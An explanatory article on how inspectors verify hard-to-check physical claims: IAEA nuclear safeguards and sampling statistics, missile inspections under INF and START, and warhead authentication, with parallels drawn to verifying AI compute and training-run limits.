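# Verifying Hard-to-Inspect Physical Claims in Arms Control and AI Compute Governance

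## What does it mean to verify a physical claim?

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party's claim is true or its promise has been kept. In arms control the parties are usually states, and the claims concern physical things: how many missiles a state has, what a factory makes, whether anyone has set off a nuclear explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, dates its first field inspection to 1962 in its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022). More recently, researchers have asked whether similar methods could check promises about artificial intelligence, since the largest AI systems depend on many specialised computer chips.

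One example of a physical claim is "this canister holds a permitted missile". The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. Both travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar rail cars, so an inspector at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory could see little difference between them. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the main difference was inside. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage of 3.07 metres.

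A visitor to a building full of chips cannot check the claim "these chips are not training a large model" by looking, because the racks, cables and cooling equipment look the same whatever the machines are working on. A model is the mathematical core of an AI system, and training is the computation that builds it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early technical scheme for checking such claims, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data.

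### Five sources of difficulty

Five features make claims like these hard to check, and a single claim can have several of them.

The object to be inspected may be secret. The SS-25 was among the Soviet Union's most modern missiles, so Moscow had reason to show which missile it was shipping but also to hide how the missile worked. Similarly, an AI company may want to prove that it follows a rule but refuse to let outsiders see its model or training data.

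Inspectors do not know where to go when a site is hidden. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that the IAEA's earlier system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection.

Some equipment has both lawful and unlawful uses. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on AI verification gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Finding a fermenter therefore reveals little about whether its use is lawful. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) regard computing power as much more dual-use than nuclear material or even the tools for making DNA.

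Other claims concern an event that is already over. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a doubtful tremor might require an on-site inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, as War on the Rocks recounts. The treaty agreed later that year did not ban underground tests. A training run is also an event of this kind, and the chips look the same after it as they did before.

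Finally, some quantities are not known exactly by anyone. Inspectors can count missiles, but plutonium in a processing plant comes as powder and solution, which staff have to weigh and sample, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA calls the difference between a plant's books and its measured stock "material unaccounted for". Because some difference is normal, a state could remove a small amount and pass the loss off as measurement error. The agency warns that the chance of detecting this is low where measurements are poor or the plant is very large.

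### Chips, training runs and thresholds

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of these chips, with the power, cooling and network links they need. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, through thousands or millions of small updates. In 2023 Shavit described training runs that used hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months. Cankaya and colleagues now design checks for data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Inference means running a finished model, using its weights to answer users. A workload is the job a set of chips is doing.

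A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a rule can use either measure. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

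Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt facility holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rate of an H100, the facility would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days of continuous use. A facility half the size would need 60 days. An outsider who knows the number of chips can therefore work out how quickly the owner could reach a given total, but not whether the owner has done so.

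A compute threshold is an amount of computation or chip capacity above which a rule applies. The article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and accept monitoring of it. Such a rule uses computation as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the resulting model will be. Shavit accepted total computation as an indicator of capability but cautioned that researchers could not reliably predict particular abilities from it. The computation needed for dangerous abilities may also fall over time, which would push the threshold down and bring more facilities, including smaller ones, under the rule.

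### Evidence and judgement

Arms controllers distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is gathering data relevant to an obligation. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes verification as a political-level judgement on whether a party is complying. In the United States, different agencies handle the two. When a president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department supplies a formal verification assessment, and the intelligence agencies will probably supply their own monitoring assessment, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

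The dispute of 1963 shows why the distinction matters. The numbers three and seven reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and no seismologist had derived either one. Better instruments would have reduced the doubt, but the governments would still have had to decide how much of it to tolerate.

The prover is the party making a claim, and the verifier is the party checking it. Checking usually starts from a declaration, a formal statement of what the prover has, where it is and what it is for. Shavit assumes that the prover may gain by breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

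### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the prover declared is accurate, and complete if the prover declared everything it should have. Under the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could check both by confirming the declared numbers at a site and the absence of any other item of inspection there. FAS's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* reproduces the sentence that gave them both tasks.

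Correctness is the easier of the two to verify, because the declaration gives inspectors a list from which they can draw random entries to check. If a share p of the entries is false, the chance that k random checks will hit at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, one record in a thousand is false, and 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting. That chance is almost the same whether the full set holds a million records or a billion.

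Inspectors can't find undeclared items by sampling a declaration, because the sample can include only what the prover listed. One undeclared missile is enough to prove a declaration incomplete, but a search that finds nothing proves it complete only if inspectors looked everywhere with a method that would have detected any undeclared item. Inspectors can come close to this inside one building, but across a whole country they have to rely on indirect evidence, which supports weaker conclusions.

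The IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use only if it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in that state. It says that absolute assurance is not possible. In 1993, the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on whether states' declarations were complete, after undeclared nuclear activities were discovered in states that had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material.

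With AI, the verifier often has to establish that a training run did not happen. Shavit proposes to do this partly by checking what the chips were used for. If the owner can account for the work its chips have done, little capacity is left for a forbidden run. This works only for chips the verifier knows about. Cankaya and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work on a known cluster of chips and undeclared chips elsewhere as separate problems, and their design does not address the second.

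Those missing chips may be the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as an agreement's threshold falls, the search for hidden capacity is the first part to become unworkable. In the data they use, hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no known owner. Unlike nuclear material, chips also give off no radiation that a detector at a border could pick up, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts among the limits of the nuclear analogy.

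### Missed violations and false alarms

Detection probability is the chance that a method will flag a given violation, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it will flag lawful activity as a violation. With the same instruments and amount of data, a verifier can improve one only by worsening the other.

Plutonium accounting shows why. Suppose that an honest plant's yearly balance is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 4 kg, and that a cheating state removes 8 kg, the amount from which the IAEA considers it possible to make a nuclear explosive. Results from the honest plant will cluster around zero and results from the cheating plant around 8 kg, but the two spreads overlap, so a shortfall of 5 kg could come from either. Inspectors must still choose the shortfall at which to raise the alarm. The table gives the outcomes of three choices, assuming normally distributed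 errors.

| Standard deviation of the balance | Gap that triggers an alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 9.3 kg | 1% | 37% |
| 4 kg | 6.6 kg | 5% | 64% |
| 2 kg | 4.7 kg | 1% | 95% |

Lowering the alarm level from 9.3 kg to 6.6 kg catches much more cheating, but it also raises a false alarm for one in twenty material balances where no one cheated. Halving the measurement error improves detection far more, without increasing false alarms. How to halve the error depends on its source. Repeated measurements average out random error, but they don't correct for a scale that always reads slightly high.

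The IAEA generally fixes the false-alarm rate first, at a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of false leads its staff must investigate. Keeping this rate low also lowers the chance of detection wherever the measurements are poor. Anyone trying to recognise a training run from a data centre's power draw has to make a similar trade-off, because lawful work can produce a similar pattern.

### Detection in time

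Verification can work without catching every violation, but it must make detection likely enough, and early enough for others to respond, that a state expects to lose by cheating. The IAEA lists deterrence through the risk of early detection among its objectives and concedes that the effect is essentially impossible to quantify. The detection probabilities it plans for are often modest, with common settings of 20%, 50% and 90% for random sampling. Repeated inspections raise the chance of detection when the cheating has to continue. If four independent inspections each have a 50% chance of finding a violation, it will escape all four about 6% of the time.

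How early inspectors must detect cheating depends on how long the cheater needs to finish. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days. Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect missing material.

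A training run of weeks or months sets a comparable deadline. Shavit warns that once the run is over, its owner can copy the weights undetectably. His scheme would let inspectors establish whether a chip owner had carried out a forbidden run in the past few months. That could deter an owner who fears exposure, but an inspection after the run would not get the model back. More frequent checks would shorten the delay before detection, though each one may also expose more of what a state wants to keep secret.

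Deterrence also depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. The bargain described in the War on the Rocks article assumes that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly, so a warning still leaves the other side time to respond. But the article acknowledges that a large enough lead in AI might give a state a lasting, decisive advantage. A state that believed this could cheat even if it were almost certain to be caught.

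## How do inspectors check a declared quantity?

Under the IAEA's safeguards system, a state reports what nuclear material it holds, inspectors compare its records with the material itself, and seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

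### From declaration to measurement

Before a new plant receives any nuclear material, the state describes the plant's layout, the material it will handle and the route the material will take. Inspectors visit to confirm that the building matches the description, and they keep the right to return until they have verified that the plant is decommissioned. The agency divides the plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can account for all material that enters, leaves or stays. For each zone, the state reports every receipt, shipment and loss, and periodically submits a full list of the stock.

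Inspectors then audit the books. They calculate how much the zone should hold that day by taking the stock figure from their previous inspection, adding what has come in since and subtracting what has gone out. They compare the entries with shipping papers, weighing records and laboratory results. At a reactor, they also use the amount of heat it has produced to help calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel. The agency also matches each shipment with a receipt at the other end. In an example from the IAEA, the sender records 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, leaving a 5 kg difference to test against the expected measurement error.

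An operator who falsified every document consistently could pass this audit, so inspectors also have to examine the material. The operator lists every item in stock, and the inspectors count the items, check their identity numbers against the list and choose some to measure. Counting would not reveal a dummy fuel assembly, or material borrowed from another plant for the inspection. To guard against borrowing, the agency makes random visits at short notice to plants that make reactor fuel. The operators of these plants submit operating data in near real time, so inspectors can compare what they find with figures the operator submitted before learning of the visit.

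Many measurements leave the item intact. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, which inspectors can use to identify the contents of a closed container. Plutonium also releases neutrons in small bursts as some of its nuclei split, and inspectors can estimate its mass by counting neutrons that arrive almost together. Used fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow that inspectors can see from above the pool with a special viewer. For a more exact result, they weigh a container, take a small sample and send it to a laboratory, usually the agency's own in Seibersdorf, Austria.

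Repeating these measurements at every visit would take too long, so once inspectors have measured an item, they can seal its container or point a camera at it. This preserves what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the item has been. A seal is meant to reveal entry, because it can't stop anyone with a cutter. Some seals are loops of wire or optical fibre with a unique number and markings. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and logs each opening. Inspectors also examine the loop and the container, because a thief could leave the seal intact and cut through the back of the box.

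If a seal is broken, the agency measures the material again to find out whether any is missing, since staff may have broken the seal by accident or in an emergency. Where measuring again would be difficult, the agency normally installs two kinds of device from the start, so that the record continues if one fails.

### Significant quantities and deadlines

Inspectors plan this work around an amount and a deadline. The amount is the "significant quantity", the agency's estimate of how much material could be enough for a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, the figure used earlier, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. A state would therefore reach it with about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. For less enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235.

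These values allow for material lost during manufacture, but critics consider them too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. A state with low technical capability would need about 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, and a state with high capability about 3 kg. For a 5-kiloton weapon, the low-capability state would need 4 kg. If these estimates are right, a state could divert enough plutonium for a bomb while staying below the amount inspectors plan to detect.

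The deadlines follow from the conversion times described earlier, the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set itself these goals for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity:

| Material | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 3 months |
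| Low-enriched and natural uranium, thorium | 1 year |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may allow more time between checks in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency still applied the one-month goal to highly enriched uranium in July 2025, when it reminded Iran that a check was overdue.

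A goal of one month sets how often inspectors look for a loss. Their chance of finding one at each inspection depends on how many items they measure and how well, so a loss may go undetected for more than a month.

### How many items to measure

Suppose that a store contains N items, that a cheat has falsified D of them, and that inspectors measure n items at random. Each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping selection, so all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If b is the chance of a complete miss that the inspectors are willing to accept, setting the two equal gives the number they must measure:

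n = N(1 − b^(1/D)), rounded up.

Inspectors do not know D, the number of falsified items, but they can find the smallest value that matters by dividing the significant quantity by the average content of an item. If a store holds 1,000 cans with 0.4 kg of plutonium in each, a cheat who wants 8 kg has to empty 20 of them. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one empty can, b, the chance of selecting none, is 0.1, and n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/20)), or about 108.7. The inspectors must therefore measure 109 cans.

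This result is slightly higher than necessary. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the formula approximates an exact calculation, which gives 108 here. The choice of significant quantity affects the sample size much more. To detect a loss of 4 kg, which a cheat could achieve by emptying only 10 cans, inspectors would have to measure 206 cans.

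Someone who expected inspectors to look for empty cans might instead take a little material from many cans. Inspectors would then be more likely to select a falsified can but less likely to recognise it, as the following table shows for the same store.

| How the cheat removes 8 kg | Cans falsified | Cans to measure for a 90% chance of selecting one | Shortage in each falsified can |
|---|---|---|---|
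| Takes everything from each can | 20 | 109 | 400 g |
| Takes half | 40 | 56 | 200 g |
| Takes a tenth | 200 | 12 | 40 g |

Because inspectors don't know how someone would cheat, they plan for every method. They can check most of the sample with a quick instrument that reveals empty cans, use a more accurate one on fewer cans, and send material from a few to the laboratory. If an instrument sometimes passes a falsified can as normal, the real chance of detection is below 90%.

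The calculation also assumes that every can started with the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines this assumption, which makes planning practical but is rarely true of a real store. Suppose the ten fullest cans in the example above held 0.8 kg each. A cheat could take 8 kg from those ten alone, and a random sample of 109 cans would include at least one of them only 69% of the time.

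The formula works for anything inspectors can list and identify, including AI chips, but not for plutonium moving through a plant as a liquid, because there are no separate items to sample.

### Material unaccounted for

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. Inspectors there have to draw up a balance. They start with the stock at the beginning of the period, add receipts, subtract shipments and other recorded removals, and compare the result with the stock they find at the end:

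material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If measurement finds 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for. Where material is stored as sealed, countable items rather than handled as powder or liquid, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

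Besides passing a loss off as measurement error, a state could claim that the plutonium is still there, for example by recording a half-empty container as full. The balance would then show no loss, but an inspector who measured that container could find the fraud. The state could also overstate how much plutonium went into waste, which would make the loss look smaller. Inspectors therefore verify the waste figures too, and calculate the balance themselves from their own measurements.

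The measurement error determines how large a shortage must be to suggest that material is missing. The IAEA gives an expected uncertainty in the material balance for each type of plant, as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. At a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity.

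With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the highest that the agency's 2001 glossary describes as usual, inspectors would raise the alarm at a measured shortage of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. The true loss would have to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, at about 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm. If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. The 30 kg in the example above is below the threshold and would not raise an alarm.

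The 1% figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and a plant with better instruments could measure more accurately. But even if the error were half as large, inspectors could reliably detect only losses of about 130 kg or more.

Specialists have known about the problem since at least 1990, when Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described it in a paper on whether the agency's safeguards at such plants were effective. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls that paper seminal and draws on it to argue that the agency should improve basic accountancy at declared plants. It raises the concern that the agency will neglect this work in favour of integrated safeguards, under which it can inspect some plants less intensively in states where it has found no sign of undeclared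 activity.

A study on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, was less pessimistic about smaller plants. At a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors could meet their goals against a state that removed material gradually if the designers built in certain features, but not otherwise. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need some further capability. Effective inspection required substantial resources in every case the study examined.

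### How the IAEA tries to close the gap

One remedy is to draw up the balance more often. If the 8,000 kg plant did so every month, and the error were still 1% of the material handled, the standard deviation for each month would be 6.7 kg. Inspectors could then detect a sudden loss of about 22 kg with the same probabilities as before. A weekly balance would reduce the detectable loss to about 5 kg, which is below the significant quantity.

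The real improvement would be smaller, because someone has to measure the plutonium inside tanks and pipes each time, and a shorter period does not reduce the error in that measurement. More tests also mean more false alarms. With twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a plant that had diverted nothing would have a 46% chance of at least one alarm a year.

Frequent balances are also much less useful against slow theft. A state that wanted 8 kg could take 0.67 kg a month for a year, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. Inspectors can add up the monthly results to look for a trend. If the errors were entirely random, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the year would be about 23 kg. But if an instrument had the same bias every month, the errors would add up to 80 kg again.

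The agency therefore also watches for material being removed. Instruments in the plant can run continuously without an inspector present, with encryption and tamper protection to keep the operator from altering the data. In a near-real-time system, software compares the events the operator declared with those the instruments recorded. It can confirm that the two match before the operator takes a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding shut a canister of used fuel. A state that wanted to divert material would then have to hide an unexplained movement as well as a small shortage.

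Containment also makes it harder to remove nuclear material secretly. Walls limit the ways out, cameras cover them, and radiation detectors at doorways can register the material as it passes. These detectors might catch the removal of a few kilograms of plutonium, even if that amount is too small to show up in the annual balance.

However, the chance that these extra measures will succeed is hard to estimate. The probabilities in a material balance come from known measurement errors, but there are no comparable statistics on how well a state can defeat a camera. The agency also treats seals and cameras as a complement to accountancy, and measures the material to resolve any doubts they raise. If surveillance failed at a very large plant, inspectors would have to fall back on a material balance that is uncertain by tens of kilograms. Confidence in safeguards at such plants therefore depends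 heavily on several imperfect methods not failing at the same time.

### Counting missiles

Missiles are easier to check in one respect, because inspectors can count them in whole numbers and do not have to allow for measurement error. But one missile can look like another, and a state can move missiles between bases or show inspectors the same one twice.

Under START and its successor New START, each side gave the other a list of its strategic missiles, launchers and bombers, with their types and locations. They renewed the list every six months and reported changes in between. START required unique identifiers, which are serial numbers that inspectors could read, on missiles for mobile launchers. New START extended them to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber it covered. These numbers prevent a state from presenting one missile at two bases as two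 different missiles, or from replacing a missile without reporting the change. A missile whose number is not on the list is evidence of a violation wherever inspectors find it.

Inspectors tested the lists by visiting bases at short notice. They named the base only after arriving in the country, and the host then had to stop moving the relevant items out. Under the START inspection rules reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors could confirm the type of an uncovered missile by viewing and measuring it. A member of the host's escort chose where they measured. The treaty also set size criteria for the search for undeclared items, so a shed too small to hold a missile needed less attention than a hangar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1* lists separate rules for confirming missile dimensions, for approved equipment and for radiation detectors.

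New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were under covers. The treaty also let inspectors test objects on a missile or at a base that could be mistaken for warheads, checking for neutrons to confirm that the objects were not nuclear. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes equipment that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, designed for this check. American inspectors had recently used it in Russia for the first time.

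The arithmetic for ten visits is the same as for cans of plutonium. Suppose a country has 40 bases and has given false counts at four of them. Inspectors who visit ten different bases at random have a 70% chance of choosing at least one of the four. If only one base's count is false, the chance is 25%. The system was therefore better suited to detecting cheating large enough to matter militarily than to finding a single extra missile. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

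### Watching a factory gate

The INF Treaty's limit was simpler to check because it was zero. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the two countries had three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After that, a single SS-20 would be a violation, and inspectors did not have to reconcile a changing stock. But they had to make sure that no new SS-20s were leaving the Votkinsk factory, which was still making the similar but permitted SS-25.

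According to FAS, the treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other's territory. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

At Magna, inspectors observed the departing traffic and patrolled the perimeter fence. They inspected any vehicle carrying a missile stage, and any cargo that its owner had declared to be longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. American escorts confirmed their measurements, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The size limits let the inspectors concentrate on cargo that could contain a banned missile.

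At Votkinsk, inspectors could not tell SS-20 and SS-25 missiles apart in their canisters with a tape measure. The Americans therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a missile's rail car. Its high-energy beam could pass through a canister and show where one rocket stage ended and the next began. The two missiles' second stages differed in length, so an image of the right section could distinguish them without showing the whole missile.

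CargoScan took a long time to get working. In June 1989, a year after the treaty came into force, Soviet engineers still had to finish the buildings, the Americans had to deliver and test the equipment, and Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and the procedures for using it. The two governments signed an agreement on the details that December. In March 1990, about 20 months after the right to station inspectors at the plant took effect, they still had not settled how to use CargoScan, the inspectors' most important instrument. They disagreed about whether it was ready, and a missile left the factory during the dispute. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

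CargoScan could check only missiles that passed through the gate at Votkinsk, so it could not rule out that an SS-20 built earlier was in an SS-25 canister at a missile base. At bases, inspectors could instead measure the neutrons that plutonium in the warheads emits, which pass through the canister wall. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two produced different neutron patterns. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring at agreed points outside the canister, without opening it. This method would not have worked at the factory, because missiles left before receiving their warheads.

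## How can a secret object be checked without revealing it?

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need to know that the warhead is real, because the state could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. But the inspectors must not learn the weapon's design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) lists three requirements for an ideal check. It must clear every real warhead, raise an alarm on every fake, and reveal nothing except whether the object is genuine.

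States keep weapon designs secret partly to stop other countries from copying them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) adds that a state could lose confidence in its own deterrent if a rival could model its weapons more precisely. Disclosure may also be illegal. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) mentions a widespread view that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits it.

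American and Soviet negotiators mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, launchers and bombers. They assumed that these were a good guide to how many nuclear strikes a state could carry out, and inspectors could check them with what Baker calls mostly simple measurement. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) points out that even New START attributed warheads to the missiles and bombers that carried them instead of monitoring the warheads directly. The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage, so a state could take one off a missile and keep it. According to Kowitt and colleagues, no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement.

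### The 1967 field test

In the 1960s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy some nuclear weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. American officials ran Field Test FT-34, part of a programme called Project Cloud Gap, to learn whether they could demonstrate the destruction convincingly and how many secrets they would reveal by doing so. The test took place at four plants of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then produced American nuclear weapons. The commission's staff had expected the test to be of doubtful value, according to a memo by the commission (1967).

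The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports a test in which the organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes. They recruited 26 inspectors, nearly all serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry, and divided them into teams of two or four. The teams worked at four levels of access, each adding to the one before.

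| What inspectors could newly do | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | All calls correct | Classified items revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View, weigh and measure the outside | 85% | 3% | 48% | 34 |
| Look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 90% | 40% | 68% | 41 |
| Take photographs and use neutron and gamma-ray instruments | 92% | 53% | 75% | 60 |
| Study X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 80% | 112 |

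The number of classified items covers the whole exercise at each level, including tours of the plants and inspections of dismantled parts.

Inspectors were told to call an object real unless they could give a reason to doubt it, which helps explain why they did much better on real weapons than on fakes. Someone who called every object real would have been right 56% of the time, more often than the teams with the least access. X-rays raised the share of correct calls by only five percentage points but nearly doubled the number of classified items revealed.

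These figures partly reflect the organisers' choices. They built three types of fake that inspectors should have recognised at successively higher levels of access, and a fourth that they expected to pass at every level. A state trying to cheat would use only the best fake it could make. On the other hand, the organisers did not try to hide classified information. The agency thought that a state could protect most of it by using a specially prepared building, masking some features and allowing inspectors only to look. But inspectors would then have little chance of spotting a fake. To be reasonably certain that the weapons were real, they would need complete access to the dismantling.

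Some of the leaks would have been hard to foresee. The length of an antenna on the outside of one weapon revealed the frequency of its radar. Inspectors also deduced classified facts from empty shipping containers, which were not secret on their own.

The inspectors did much worse in the laboratories, where they checked the uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons. Plant staff secretly swapped materials or altered instruments in 187 sample operations. Inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or the staff made mistakes. A final team of professional scientists caught none. The agency concluded that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory that analyses the samples.

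### Measurements in the Black Sea

All the FT-34 inspectors were American. In July 1989, American scientists measured another country's warhead, a Soviet one on board the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships, but the US government argued that nobody could verify such a limit. The Soviet government and the Natural Resources Defense Council organised the experiment to show that ships could be inspected for warheads.

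According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990), the experiment was the first time the US or Soviet government had knowingly let outsiders bring a high-resolution gamma-ray detector close to one of its warheads. The Americans placed the detector on a Soviet missile launcher, directly above the warhead. About ten minutes of measurement gave clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A Soviet team in a helicopter detected neutrons from the warhead up to 76 metres away, but another Soviet team, with gamma-ray detectors on a passing ship, did not detect it.

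The conditions were favourable because the launcher stood unshielded above the deck and the Soviet team showed the Americans where the warhead was. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding a warhead that a crew has hidden or shielded. The scientists also did not have to distinguish the warhead from a fake that contained the same materials.

Fetter and colleagues concluded that the gamma-ray measurements revealed no sensitive design information. But the readings surprised the American scientists in two respects, so they learned something about the warhead beyond its presence. Fichtlscherer and colleagues think the publications that followed, which included theoretical models, are probably the most precise public source on how a real nuclear weapon is built. A host might reasonably hesitate to give inspectors the full readings from many warheads.

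### Attributes and templates

Inspectors do not need the full readings if they only need to know whether an object passes a few agreed tests. Under the attribute method, the two sides might agree that a plutonium component must contain plutonium, that the plutonium must be weapon-grade, and that its amount must exceed a set minimum. But a large enough lump of weapon-grade plutonium would pass all three tests without being part of a weapon. A stricter test would exclude more fakes but also reveal more. For example, if the minimum were close to the amount in a real weapon, the test would reveal roughly how much plutonium the weapon contained.

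The template method instead compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A fake then has to match the reference in everything the instrument measures, which is much harder than passing three tests. The difficulty is finding a genuine reference, because if the reference is a fake, every copy of it will pass. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) proposes that hosts and inspectors use a randomly selected weapon as the reference. A weapon taken from a missile on active duty is unlikely to be a dummy, since the state relies on that missile for its defence.

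Inspectors must then keep the reference, or the record of its measurements, under seal for as long as they use it. They also need a separate reference for each type of warhead. Two genuine warheads of the same type may differ slightly, and *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) lists the effect of this variation among the questions for further study. Choosing how much difference to permit involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cheating as plutonium accounting does.

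### A device that both sides must trust

Both methods involve measuring something secret. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only the answer, for example a green light for a pass and a red one for a failure.

The host has to check that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspectors have to check that its result is correct (authentication). If the inspectors supply the device, the host will worry about a hidden memory or transmitter, and if the host supplies it, the inspectors will worry about a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, which makes both checks difficult. Examining the electronics may not be enough, because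 a modern chip can have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to show.

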